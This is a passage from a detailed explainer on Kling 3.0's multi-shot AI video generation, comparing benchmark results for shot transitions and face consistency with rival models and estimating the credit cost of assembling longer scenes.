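Most conversations happen in one place, so the model has to change the view without changing the setting. This was much harder for some systems than cutting to a new location.

Kling 2.6 produced 52.3% of the requested transitions in scripts with several locations, but only 11.5% in scripts with one location. The difference was clearest in four-second scripts with a single hard cut, where the model made two shots in 15 of the 22 scripts that changed location and in none of the 37 that didn't.

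Scripts with several locations might differ in other ways, so Huang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they rewrote 24 single-location scripts to move the second shot somewhere else. They kept the action, people, camera directions and times the same. Kling 2.6 changed shots in only one video from the original scripts but in 15 from the rewritten ones. A new location evidently triggered a shot change, while an explicit request for a cut usually had no effect.

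Kling 3.0 produced 97.3% of the requested transitions within one place and 98.3% in scripts with several places, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This matters more for film-making than the overall total because it means the model can cut from one character to another without changing the location. Seedance 2.0 and Sora 2 Pro did about as well as Kling, while Veo 3.1 produced 79.7% within one place and 94.3% in scripts with several.

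The transition measure ignores extra cuts, so these percentages don't show whether a clip also contains cuts that weren't requested. Extra cuts do lower the timing score, and they can't have been common in Kling 3.0's base videos, because 95% of those had the right number of shots.

### Whether people, objects and places stay the same

Huang and colleagues use "entity" for any person, animal or object in a script, which is different from an element in Kling. To score entity and background consistency, they gave each video and its script to Qwen3.8, a vision-language model from Alibaba. They told it to list visible changes between shots before giving a rating from 1 to 5, and not to penalise changes that the script requested or that came from a new viewpoint, a different pose or the lighting.

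Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0 had these scores on the videos that could be compared:

| | Kling 3.0 | Seedance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | 92.0 | 94.1 |
| Backgrounds | 85.8 | 86.1 |
| Faces | 58.6 | 78.3 |

A score of 92.0 corresponds to an average rating of about 4.7 out of 5, and 85.8 to about 4.4. Both are good results for a model working from text alone. They support the idea that generating shots together helps keep a subject consistent, though Huang and colleagues didn't test Kling 3.0 with shots generated separately. The closest comparison is VGoT, which generates each shot independently. It scored below 50 for both entities and backgrounds in the 4- and 8-second tests, counting videos without comparable shots as zero, but it is a different model, so its lower scores may have other causes.

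Seedance's small leads for entities and backgrounds don't mean much, because these two measures agree only moderately with human ratings. Its 20-point lead for faces is much harder to dismiss.

To compare faces, software converts each one into a list of numbers and calculates how similar the lists are. It compares every face in one shot with the most similar face of the same person in the other, which reduces the effect of a turned head. Huang and colleagues then adjust the similarity so that 0.3, a common threshold for accepting that two pictures show the same person, becomes a score of 60.

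Kling 3.0's average of 58.6 is therefore close to the point where face recognition software would no longer reliably match the two faces to one person. Even videos that the human raters considered fully consistent had an average similarity of 0.515, which corresponds to a score of about 84 out of 100. Seedance 2.0 is fairly near that level, and Kling 3.0 is well below it.

A character can have a high entity score and a low face score in the same video, because the entity rating is designed to exclude facial identity. In one of the paper's examples, a woman's clothing stays similar from a wide shot to a close-up, but her face changes.

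Kling offers elements to address this problem, but the test doesn't use them, though a creator normally would for an important character. An element might raise the face score considerably, but MSBench doesn't measure the effect.

### Why Kling 2.6's higher face score is misleading

Kling 2.6 scored higher than 3.0 for face consistency, 66.0 to 58.6, but its average covers only 17.3% of the videos in which it should have shown the same person in more than one shot. In the rest, the scoring software couldn't find the same person's face in two shots, often because the video had only one shot.

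The published percentages imply that 81 base scripts were eligible for the face test. Kling 2.6's score therefore comes from only 14 videos, while Kling 3.0's comes from about 63. The table includes approximate figures worked out from the results for the two clip lengths:

| | Kling 2.6 | Kling 3.0 | Seedance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible videos that could be scored | 17.3% | About 78% | About 94% |
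| Average face score for those videos | 66.0 | 58.6 | 78.3 |
| Average when the others count as zero | 11.4 | About 46 | About 73 |

The 14 videos may also have been unusually easy. If Kling 2.6 succeeded mainly with scripts that called for large, front-facing portraits, its average would be high even if it would have done badly on the other scripts. A fair comparison would use only the scripts for which both models produced a pair of faces the software could score.

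Kling 3.0 scores far higher than Kling 2.6 when failures count as zero, which shows that it is much more likely to give the creator two shots of the same recognisable person. There are too few videos from Kling 2.6 to tell which model better preserves a face after a cut.

Kling 3.0 also has missing scores. It almost always cut when asked, but in about 22% of the eligible videos the scoring software couldn't match any person's face across two shots. The face might have been too small, turned away, or changed too much. Huang and colleagues report that human raters consistently gave such videos low marks, so at least some of them were probably real failures.

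### Results for 15-second scripts

The longest scripts have four to six shots in 15 seconds, so they resemble the scenes for which Kling AI promotes its multi-shot modes. Four systems did clearly better than the others:

| | Kling 3.0 | Seedance 2.0 | MiniMax H3 | Wan2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested transitions present | 99.6 | 95.3 | 97.9 | 99.5 |
| Transition type correct, when present | 50.9 | 76.5 | 78.8 | 50.4 |
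| Cut timing | 74.5 | 51.8 | 42.7 | 68.1 |
| Camera control | 56.3 | 51.0 | 49.0 | 47.4 |
| Entities | 97.3 | 96.8 | 95.9 | 91.3 |
| Backgrounds | 90.2 | 89.5 | 96.3 | 87.4 |
| Faces | 67.9 | 85.6 | 72.7 | 66.0 |
| Final score | 77.4 | 79.2 | 79.5 | 77.1 |

The consistency scores here count failed comparisons as zero. Kling 3.0 came third again, but the test used only 50 scripts, so its narrow lead over Alibaba's Wan2.6 could be due to chance.

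Kling 3.0 had the highest average score of the nine systems on the longer scripts, across transitions, timing, camera directions and content. Its cut-timing score fell from 82.4 to 74.5, while Seedance 2.0's fell from about 70 to 51.8. In a typical five-shot script, a score of 74.5 corresponds to an error of a little over half a second at each of the four cuts, if the clip has no extra shots.

Kling 3.0's type score rose from 39.7 to 50.9 in longer clips. Half of the transitions in the 15-second scripts are hard cuts, so a system that makes only hard cuts would score about 50. Kling 3.0 produced 99% of the hard cuts correctly, but only about 3% of the dissolves, fades and wipes, so the higher score doesn't mean it makes better dissolves in longer clips.

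Kling 3.0's face score also rises with clip length, from 38.8 at four seconds to 50.7 at eight and 67.9 at 15, counting failures as zero. This probably doesn't mean that faces drift less in longer scenes. One turned head can make the comparison impossible in a two-shot clip, while a five-shot clip gives the software more chances to find the same person twice. The longer clips also come from different scripts, which may affect the scores.

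### Which Kling mode was tested?

Huang and colleagues don't name the Kling 3.0 mode they used, but it was most likely Multi-Shot. Custom Multi-Shot would have required separate text and a separate length for each shot, and they gave every system each script as one block of text, including times and transitions. They list only HoloCine, MultiShotMaster and VGoT as receiving the shot lengths separately.

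The switch was probably on. Kling AI says that with the switch off, the model makes a single shot by default, yet in this test it produced 97.4% of the requested transitions. The switch could still have been off, since that setting also takes a single prompt.

If so, the results show how well Kling 3.0 extracts a detailed plan from one long prompt, and they may underestimate what Custom Multi-Shot can do. Custom Multi-Shot takes each shot's length separately, so the model wouldn't have to find it in the text. Cut timing would probably benefit most, although separate lengths don't guarantee accuracy. VGoT received them and still averaged only about 69, partly because it can generate only certain clip lengths. Kling's whole-second rule could cause similar errors if a script changes shots after two and a half seconds.

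Custom Multi-Shot is less likely to fix the transitions. Kling AI's *Text to Video* API page lists no setting for transitions between shots in a custom plan, so a creator would still have to request a dissolve in words, as the MSBench scripts did.

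## What do other tests and users report?

Results from other tests are more mixed than those from MSBench. In these tests, Kling 3.0 is better than Kling 2.6 at following long scripts and giving several people the right features. The overall look of its videos also stays fairly consistent from shot to shot. Dialogue in multi-shot clips is much less reliable, and results differ on how often the model makes the requested number of shots. None of the tests compares the same multi-shot scene with and without an element.

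### ByteDance's ratings

The most detailed ratings of Kling 2.6 and 3.0 come from a competitor, ByteDance's Seed research team, which scored both models alongside its own in its April 2026 paper, *Seedance 2.0*.

The team designed the test with media professionals and recruited evaluators from advertising and game production. Experts judged subjective qualities, such as aesthetics, without knowing which model had made each video. Software measured more objective ones, such as the stability of movement. Prompt following, the most relevant measure here, presumably came from human raters too. It runs from 1 to 5:

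| Type of prompt | Starting from | Kling 2.6 | Kling 3.0 | Seedance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined shot instructions | Text | 2.71 | 2.57 | 3.29 |
| Editing rhythm | Text | 2.57 | 2.50 | 3.14 |
| Long script | Text | 2.00 | 2.86 | 3.29 |
| Matching features to several subjects | Text | 2.14 | 3.14 | 3.86 |
| Combined shot instructions | Image | 2.43 | 2.93 | 3.53 |
| 15-second script | Image | 2.13 | 3.00 | 3.87 |

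ByteDance Seed counts a score of 3 or more as usable. Across all text prompts, 42% of Kling 2.6's videos reached that level for prompt following, compared with 59% for Kling 3.0 and 85% for Seedance 2.0.

Blind rating stops raters from favouring a familiar name, but ByteDance still chose the prompts and categories, which is a reason to be cautious about Seedance's lead. That choice matters less for the comparison between the two Kling models, because ByteDance has little to gain from favouring either.

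### Why the ratings show no gain in shot instructions

Kling 3.0 scored slightly lower than 2.6 on combined shot instructions from text. This is compatible with the large improvement that Huang and colleagues found in making planned cuts.

The first reason is that this category has only seven prompts, judging by the published averages. Kling 2.6 would have 19 points in total and Kling 3.0 would have 18, so the apparent decline is a single point on one video. The gain in matching features to several subjects, from 15 points to 22, is harder to attribute to chance, though it is also based on seven prompts.

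The two tests also measure success differently. In MSBench, a video can score well for its cuts even if the people in it do the wrong thing, while a prompt-following score covers the whole request. If Kling 3.0 cuts from Cindy to Mike on time but Mike stands up instead of answering, a human rater would reasonably take off points.

The prompts may differ even more than the scoring. MSBench scripts give the exact time of every shot change. ByteDance Seed doesn't publish its combined shot instructions, but it groups the image-to-video version with complex camera work. Some of its prompts may therefore describe a series of camera movements in one continuous shot, which wouldn't test cuts between shots.

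In the image-to-video tests, which seem to have used about 15 prompts per category, Kling's scores did rise, by half a point for combined shot instructions and by almost a full point for 15-second scripts. Part of the second gain may be due to clip length, because Kling 2.6 can't make a clip longer than ten seconds.

### How closely Omni matches its references

ByteDance Seed also tested how well models copy a subject from reference material. With reference images, Omni scored 2.55 out of 5 for resemblance, slightly below the older Video O1 at 2.71. Seedance 2.0 scored 3.18. Omni got full marks for following the task in half its videos, compared with about 74% for O1.

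This result counts against Kling AI's claim that Omni is significantly more consistent than O1, but the difference in resemblance is small, and the paper doesn't give the number of videos behind it. Omni also accepts references that O1 doesn't. It scored 2.50 when the subject came from a video, and 2.05 when the reference combined a picture of a person with a voice recording. Seedance scored 3.35 and 2.37 on the same tasks, so copying a face and a voice together was difficult for both models.

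These results are the closest thing to an outside test of elements, since creators build elements from the same kinds of material. But the raters compared each video with its references and didn't compare shots with each other. The paper also doesn't specify whether the team saved the subjects as elements or supplied the images directly, and it includes no matching videos made without references.

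One of its tables marks Omni as unable to take a style from a reference or continue a supplied video, but Kling AI's documentation describes ways to do both. The two companies may define these tasks differently, or ByteDance may have overlooked the features.

Omni did beat ByteDance's Seedance at preserving a supplied first frame while copying a movement from a video, scoring 4.31 out of 5 against Seedance's 2.71. According to the paper, the trade-off was that Omni's later movement was weaker.

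### Missing shots and lost lines

*CAST-Bench* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, November 2026) tested both Video 3.0 and Omni on the same text prompts. The benchmark checks whether each sound in a video comes from the right source. Its 461 multi-shot prompts call for two to nine shots each, about 4.5 on average. The team ran each prompt three times and made clips of about ten seconds.

The Kling models received Chinese prompts because the English originals exceeded Kling's length limit, while all the other systems received English prompts. The comparison between Video 3.0 and Omni is therefore fairer than the comparison of either with Seedance.

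| Measure | Video 3.0, one shot | Video 3.0, several shots | Omni, one shot | Omni, several shots | Seedance 2.0, several shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of shots (0–1) | Not scored | 0.68 | Not scored | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Lines given to the right speaker (2–10) | 6.68 | 5.12 | 7.12 | 5.52 | 5.94 |
| Words of the dialogue correct (0–1) | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Face consistency (0–100) | 43.6 | 37.8 | 50.8 | 40.4 | 59.5 |

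The shot-count score falls in proportion to the error. If a prompt asks for four shots and the model makes three or five, the score is 0.75. A model that never cut would average 0.25 on these prompts, so both Kling models clearly cut between shots. But an average of 0.68 is equivalent to missing the requested count by slightly more than one shot in a four-shot scene.

That is much worse than in MSBench, where Kling 3.0 made the right number of shots in 95% of its videos. Kling's six-shot limit explains very little of the difference, because only 43 of the prompts ask for more than six shots. Making six shots for each of those would lower the average by 0.02.

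The Multi-Shot setting might explain more. The description of the set-up doesn't mention it, and leaving it off would make missing cuts more likely. The prompts also contain many instructions about sounds, which may compete with those about shots. The near-perfect result in MSBench evidently doesn't carry over to every kind of prompt.

For dialogue, one AI model transcribes the speech and labels the speakers, and another compares the transcript with the prompt. The speaker score correlates closely with human ratings (0.87), but it doesn't convert into a percentage of lines given to the wrong person. Both Kling models scored lower on multi-shot prompts, as did every other system that Liu and colleagues tested in both settings.

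Cuts seem to hurt sound more than extra speakers do. On speech prompts with one speaker, Video 3.0's combined score for sound fell from 66.1 in single-shot clips to 54.0 in multi-shot clips. With more than one speaker, the multi-shot score was only slightly lower, at 52.5. Omni's score fell from 71.1 to 58.9, and then to 55.9 with more than one speaker. The single-shot and multi-shot prompts describe different scenes, so cuts may not account for the whole drop. It is still worth checking the sound after every cut, even in a monologue.

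Liu and colleagues also describe two timing failures that recurred across the systems. Models cut off long lines instead of making the character speak faster, and they filled the time around short lines with unrequested speech. In the street corner scene, the man's question is at real risk of being cut off, because he has two seconds to say eight words.

Kling was weak on faces in this test too, scoring about 20 points below Seedance 2.0, as in MSBench. The absolute scores aren't comparable between the two tests, because 40% of the score in this one depends on whether the video shows the right number of people. On multi-shot prompts, Omni scored slightly higher than Video 3.0 on all four measures. The test used no references, so Omni's greater capacity for them doesn't explain its lead.

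### Scripts with more than six shots

Wei, Han and colleagues (2026) tested Kling 3.0 on scripts with even more shots in *MSAVBench*, a benchmark separate from the similarly named MSBench. The 286 prompts in MSAVBench average 7.7 shots and go up to 15. Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes the competing Wan models and invested in Kling two months after the paper appeared.

| Measure | Kling 3.0 | Seedance 2.0 | Wan2.7 |
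|---|---|---|---|
| Visual consistency across shots (0–1) | 0.856 | 0.808 | 0.803 |
| Layout consistency across shots (0–1) | 0.741 | 0.809 | 0.680 |
| Camera directions (0–1) | 0.846 | 0.801 | 0.617 |
| Consistency of each speaker's voice (0–1) | 0.657 | 0.573 | 0.641 |
| Errors per 100 words of dialogue (lower is better) | 68 | 54 | 49 |
| Overall score (0–100) | 72.25 | 75.92 | 72.26 |

Kling had the highest visual consistency of the five commercial systems in the main test. Its face scores were low elsewhere, but this measure combines the subject, background, style, lighting and colour, so a video can score well even if a face changes. Kling made more errors in the spoken words than every other commercial system except OpenAI's Sora 2. This dialogue result agrees with CAST-Bench.

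Kling's overall score fell from 73.5 on scripts with up to four shots to 70.0 on those with 11 to 15. The second score is surprisingly high given Kling's documented limit of six shots. Wei and colleagues multiply each score by the share of requested shots that the video contains, so if Kling had stopped at six, it could have scored at most 55 on an 11-shot script.

The automatic mode may therefore be able to exceed six shots, at least when a prompt asks for more. The team might instead have joined several generations, or the scoring software might have counted too many shots, since it can split one shot into two. The paper doesn't explain the result. If the team did join clips, the consistency scores wouldn't describe a single generation.

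The benchmark also has a test with reference images and voices, but Kling wasn't among the three systems in it.

*UnityShots* (2026), a paper presenting another multi-shot system, reports that Kling's individual shots look better than that system's, but that Kling has gaps in consistency when the camera angle changes. This is weak evidence about Kling 3.0 because the comparison names only "Kling", with no version number, and serves to promote a competing method.

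### Continuity beyond appearance

A character can keep the same face and clothes and still be wrong after a cut. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaShot*, a benchmark from August 2026, test for several such errors. They didn't include any Kling model, but their definitions are useful for checking a Kling clip:

- **Positions:** People and objects should stay where the earlier shots put them. If Mike has the window seat in the wide shot, he shouldn't be beside the aisle in his close-up.
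- **The state of objects:** Changes should last. If the Samoyed eats Grace's cookie in the first shot, she shouldn't be holding a whole one in the third, unless she has taken another.
- **Eyelines:** These should still match when each speaker has a separate close-up.
- **The 180-degree rule:** The camera should stay on one side of an imaginary line between the two people. Suppose Cindy is on the left of the wide shot, facing right. If the camera crosses the line for her close-up, she faces left, the same way as Mike, and the two no longer seem to be facing each other.

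Ordinary measures of subject consistency can miss all of these. A face comparison identifies Cindy as the same person whichever way she looks, and a whole cookie may match the original picture better than a half-eaten one.

For the systems in the benchmark, the average visual score was 0.78 within shots and 0.58 across shots. For emotional expression, the averages were 0.70 and 0.35. These figures suggest that a scene can be poorly connected even when its individual shots are good. They don't measure exactly how much a cut lowers quality, because the within-shot scores cover qualities such as sharpness, while the cross-shot scores cover others, such as identity.

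More detailed prompts may help. When Wang and colleagues cut the prompts for another model, LTX-2, to about half their length, its score for positions, object states and relative sizes fell from 0.786 to 0.409. Its score for film conventions, including eyelines and the 180-degree rule, fell much less, from 0.744 to 0.634. If Kling behaves similarly, that is another reason to repeat lasting changes, such as the eaten cookie, in the text of later shots.

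The layout score in MSAVBench is the closest available measure of how well Kling handles eyelines. It checks the main subject's position, direction and size from one shot to the next, and Kling came second to Seedance 2.0 among the 16 systems in the main table. Neither that score nor ByteDance's ratings measure eyelines separately, so they don't confirm Kling AI's claim that the model keeps the eye-line correct. ByteDance Seed asked its raters to look for violations of the 180-degree rule but published no separate score for them.

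### Which videos people prefer

Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, shows users two videos from unnamed models and asks which they prefer. It turns the votes into a rating similar to the Elo system in chess. ByteDance Seed reproduces the top five places for text-to-video as they stood on 8 April 2026:

| Place | Model | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seedance 2.0 | 1450 |
| 2 | Veo 3.1 with audio, 1080p | 1371 |
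| 3 | Veo 3.1 with audio | 1369 |
| 4 | Sora 2 Pro | 1364 |
| 5 | Veo 3.1 Fast with audio | 1363 |

Under the usual Elo formula, Seedance's 79-point lead means users would prefer its video to the runner-up's about 61% of the time. The differences between second and fifth place are smaller than the margins of error.

No Kling model was in Arena's top five two months after Kling 3.0 launched. Yet ByteDance's own evaluators rated Kling 3.0 above Veo 3.1 on all six overall measures for text-to-video. Arena's users may have had different tastes or tried different prompts. Kling 3.0 may also not have been ranked yet, and the top five alone doesn't show whether it was.

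Even a high Arena ranking would be weak evidence that Kling keeps subjects consistent, because users vote for the video they like better overall. They may choose one with beautiful lighting and convincing movement even though a jacket changes colour at a cut.

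## How are scenes longer than 15 seconds made, and at what cost?

Creators make a longer scene by generating several clips and editing them together. A one-minute scene needs at least four clips. At Kling's launch prices, it cost at least 720 credits in 1080p with native audio, and retakes could triple that.

Nothing carries over between separate generations unless the creator supplies it to each one. In *Complementary Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Consistent Long-Form Video Generation*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) generated 35 animated stories shot by shot with Seedance 2.0. Consistency across shots averaged 0.546 out of 1 with text prompts alone, and 0.867 when their system also supplied frames from earlier shots. Kling might score differently, but the gap is large enough to rule out relying on text alone.

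### Joining the clips

Suppose the conversation between Lena and Omar in the kitchen lasts a minute. Each step in joining the clips helps with a different kind of drift:

| Step | What it helps to keep the same | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Attach the same elements to every clip | Faces, clothes, the teapot, voices | The room, and anything that happened to the characters earlier in the scene |
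| Use a frame from one clip as the next clip's start frame | Positions, furniture and light at the join | Whatever the frame doesn't show, and the direction of any movement |
| Repeat the description of the place and light | Time of day, weather, colour of the light | The exact layout of the room |
| Edit the clips together | Sound levels, colour, pace | A face or object that came out wrong |

An element needs updating if the story changes the character's appearance. Kévin Mendiboure revised his characters' reference images after the characters were injured in his short film *Catacombs* (interviewed in Creative Bloq's *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film*, 2026). The creator could likewise build a second element of Omar with the tea stain on his sleeve.

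The start frame can also come from earlier in the previous clip. According to Adobe, Firefly's "Current frame" option uses whichever frame the creator has reached on the timeline. This helps with Video 3.0, where every bound element has to appear in the start frame. If the first clip ends on a close-up of the teapot, its last frame shows neither Lena nor Omar. An earlier wide view of both would work, provided the cups and hands are in the right positions for the next clip.

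A start frame also makes the new clip open on the same view. To open from a different angle, the creator can give Omni the frame as a reference image instead of a start frame and describe the new view in the prompt.

Movement is harder to carry over because a still contains none. If Omar is raising his cup when the first clip ends, he may lower it at the start of the second. Omni can continue from a video instead of a still, but then it doesn't generate sound. The simplest solution is to end each clip when nobody is moving much, or to begin the next one with a cut.

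The repeated text should be specific about the light. In *Echoes of the Sun*, Faure (2026) specified a single warm lamp in a cool blue room for the hospital scenes of a short film made partly with Kling 3.0, because a second lamp would change the balance of colour. He also warns against describing what a reference image already shows, because he found that this added noise. In the kitchen scene, the repeated text could therefore describe the window light and omit Lena's face, which her element already shows.

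Editing can hide some of the remaining differences. A continuous recording of kitchen noise under all four clips covers jumps in the background sound, and a shot of the teapot can separate two views of the room that don't quite match. Mendiboure edited while he was still generating clips, which let him check continuity before making the next shots.

### What a one-minute scene costs

At launch, Kling AI charged for Video 3.0 by the second. With native audio, the rate was 12 credits at 1080p or 9 at 720p. Silent video cost 8 or 6 credits, and voice control added 2 credits to the rate for video with sound. A 15-second clip at 1080p with native audio therefore cost 180 credits. Four such clips make a minute:

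| Version | One take of each clip | Three takes of each clip |
|---|---|---|
| 1080p with native audio and voice control | 840 credits | 2,520 credits |
| 1080p with native audio | 720 credits | 2,160 credits |
| 720p with native audio | 540 credits | 1,620 credits |
| 720p without sound | 360 credits | 1,080 credits |

These rates are from February 2026, so creators should check the current ones before budgeting. The guide lists video prices only in credits, so the cost in money depends on the price per credit in the creator's plan.

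Three takes may be too few. Kling AI tells makers of short films to expect to generate more shots than they keep. In an extreme case, the first 25 minutes of *Hell Grind* took 16,181 video generations for 253 final shots, or about 64 per shot, according to Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film*. The team worked on Higgsfield's platform, which hosts models from several companies, so the figure isn't a failure rate for Kling.

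Low-resolution drafts can reduce the cost. Kling AI's *Kling 3.0 15s Video* (2026) recommends using them to check flow and pacing before making the final version. Two silent 720p drafts and one full-quality take of each clip would cost 1,440 credits for the minute, a third less than three full-quality takes.

That saving depends on the final take coming out as well as the draft, but the final take is generated from scratch. Firefly lets creators reuse a seed, a number that controls the randomness, but Adobe promises similar results only if the prompt and settings also stay the same. Switching to 1080p with sound changes the settings. Creators also can't tell from a silent draft that Omar's line is too long for his shot. A draft costs half as much as a full take, so drafting saves money only if each draft avoids more than half a full take on average. Drafts are most useful for finding mistakes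 in the shot plan, which would otherwise spoil every take.

Kling 4.0 could cover the same minute in two clips, with one join instead of three. At the 15 credits per second reported at its launch, generating both clips once would cost 900 credits in total.

### One long clip or several short ones

Making the shots in one long generation helps them match, but one bad shot can mean paying for the good ones again, as in the scene with Grace and Alan. The risk grows with the number of shots.

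Suppose a creator wants six shots in 15 seconds, and each again has an independent 80% chance of coming out well. All six succeed together only 26% of the time, so the creator would need almost four generations on average. At 12 credits per second, the alternatives compare like this:

| Method | Average cost | Joins between separate generations |
|---|---|---|
| One six-shot clip, repeated until every shot is good | About 687 credits | None |
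| Two three-shot clips, each repeated until good | About 352 credits | 1 |
| Six single-shot clips, each repeated until good | 270 credits | 5 |
| One six-shot clip, with only the bad shots replaced | About 234 credits | Up to 2 for each replaced shot |

The calculation again leaves out whether the shots match, which favours the methods with more joins. A creator could reasonably pay more for a single generation when the room has no reference images or the characters' positions matter. Generating the shots together has little benefit when each one shows a different place.

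Replacing only the bad shots looks cheapest because it keeps most of the first clip. A replacement must last at least three seconds, so each attempt costs at least 36 credits, compared with 180 for the whole clip.

### Repairing one shot

Neither Kling AI's user guides nor Adobe's help page describes a way to regenerate one shot in a finished multi-shot clip. Creators can still edit the video or replace the shot themselves.

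Editing is useful when a shot works apart from a visible fault. Adobe recommends its "Prompt to edit" tool for refining a clip instead of generating it again, and Omni can also edit a supplied video. If Omar's shirt changes colour in his close-up, the creator could extract that shot, ask for the original colour and put the edited version back. Even if the edit fixes the fault, it may change other details, so the creator has to compare the shot with its neighbours again.

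If Omar says the wrong words, Omni can't replace them in an edit, so the creator has to generate a new shot using Omar's element and a good frame from the original clip. These provide references for his face and voice but not for the background noise, which the creator may have to replace across the whole scene.

### Generating the clearest shot first

Creators usually generate shots in story order, but the first shot often gives a poor view of the people in it. Lai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *GroundShot*, a paper from June, present a system that makes the most useful shots first and puts them back in order at the end. It works with existing video models and doesn't retrain them:

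1. A language model reads the whole script and lists the people, objects and places that recur.
2. For each one, it predicts which shot will show it most clearly. The system generates that shot before the others that need the same subject, as far as the competing requirements allow.
3. The system cuts each person or object out of the finished shot. For a place, it removes the people and fills in the background behind them.
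4. It rejects blurred or partly hidden views. The first sufficiently clear view becomes the subject's main reference, which later pictures can supplement but never replace.
5. Each later shot uses the references it needs. Another AI model checks the result and can request a retake.

In the train scene, the wide opening shot shows Cindy and Mike in their seats, but their faces are much clearer in the close-ups. GroundShot would probably generate the close-ups first and use them as references for the opening shot.

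Lai and colleagues tested the system on 54 scripts with 309 shots. They compared it with a simpler method that works in story order and uses the last frame with a visible face from the preceding shot as the reference. Both versions in this table used Kling, and higher scores are better:

| Measure | Carrying a frame forward | GroundShot |
|---|---|---|
| Average match to a subject's first detected appearance | 0.355 | 0.414 |
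| Weakest match to that appearance | 0.227 | 0.255 |
| Similarity of faces | 0.408 | 0.441 |
| Consistency of places | 0.583 | 0.688 |

The improvement is clear but moderate, and the weakest matches are still poor. The paper doesn't give the Kling version. Every clip was silent and lasted four seconds, so the test doesn't cover joins between longer multi-shot clips.

Further tests with another video model, Vidu, help explain the gain. The average match was 0.346 with the simple method and 0.426 with the full system. It fell to 0.355 without the reordering, which erased nearly all of the improvement, and to 0.375 when later pictures could replace the main reference. The second drop is a good reason to use the original element for every clip instead of copying each character from the previous clip.

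Turning off checking and retakes lowered the average match to 0.387, which kept only about half of the improvement over the simple method. Lai and colleagues understate this loss when they say that users can turn both off and still keep most of the benefit.

In a separate test, 48 people rated GroundShot's characters 4.18 out of 5 for consistency, compared with 3.62 for HoloCine, the next best system. The systems used different video models, so the lead may not come entirely from the reference method.

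GroundShot averaged 1.2 generations per final shot. At that rate, a minute of four-second shots would take 18 generations, or 432 credits at Kling's launch price for silent 720p video. But GroundShot used software to decide which shots were acceptable, and a director may reject many more.

A creator can use the same idea without the software. Lena, Omar and the teapot already have elements, so the kitchen would benefit most. If the third clip has the clearest view of the room, the creator could generate it first and use a frame from it as a reference for the others.

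The results from Wei, Yang and colleagues support using generated frames in this way. The two methods that reused frames from earlier shots scored 0.843 and 0.867, while two that used separately made reference images scored 0.720 and 0.743. The prompt should also specify what to ignore in a frame. In one of their examples, volcanoes from the Little Prince's old planet appeared on a new one because they were in the reference.

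### Films made with Kling 3.0

*Echoes of the Sun* is a two-part short film about a girl in a coma. Faure, one of its directors, used Seedance 2.0 for the girl's animated dream and Kling 3.0 with element references for the realistic hospital scenes. The sequence in which the girl wakes has 14 shots, too many for one Kling generation.

Faure planned all 14 shots before writing any prompts. He wrote a separate prompt for each shot but kept the camera height, the characters' positions and the colour of the light consistent across the plan. He made the voice-over in another program and added the sound effects during editing. His account, on the website of Flick, the platform he used, doesn't include the cost or the number of failed takes.

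Mendiboure is more open about the work behind *Catacombs*, which he made in a month using tools that included Seedance 2 and Kling 3. It took 242 hours and 3,229 image and video generations, though Creative Bloq doesn't break down the total by model. The calm conversations were harder to make than the fights. When he needed a reverse angle in a scene with three people, the camera often broke the 180-degree rule. Some accidents helped, such as an unplanned extreme close-up that worked better than the profile he had intended.

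Kling's publicity focuses on the finished films. Kling AI's *Beyond Realism* claims that the company's tools kept a protagonist's identity consistent throughout a production, but gives no count of rejected shots. openPR's *Global Filmmakers Are Leveraging Kling AI to Push the Boundaries of Storytelling* (2026), a press release about Kling's panel at Cannes, quotes the producer of *House of David* as saying the series cost a third of what studios had said it would need. That figure covers a production with live actors and isn't tied to Kling 3.0, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of a generated scene.

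The same press release praises Kling for preserving the intended colours and style in *Born of the Tide*. According to Mtime's *AI长片疍家风云首映，曹汉称AI技术节省制作时间* (2026), co-director Cao Han said at the December premiere that the directors drew storyboards by hand for most of the film and used 3D layouts to fix the composition before the AI generated the images. Cao also said AI saved a great deal of time compared with conventional computer animation. Even so, some of the film's consistency must come from those drawings and layouts.
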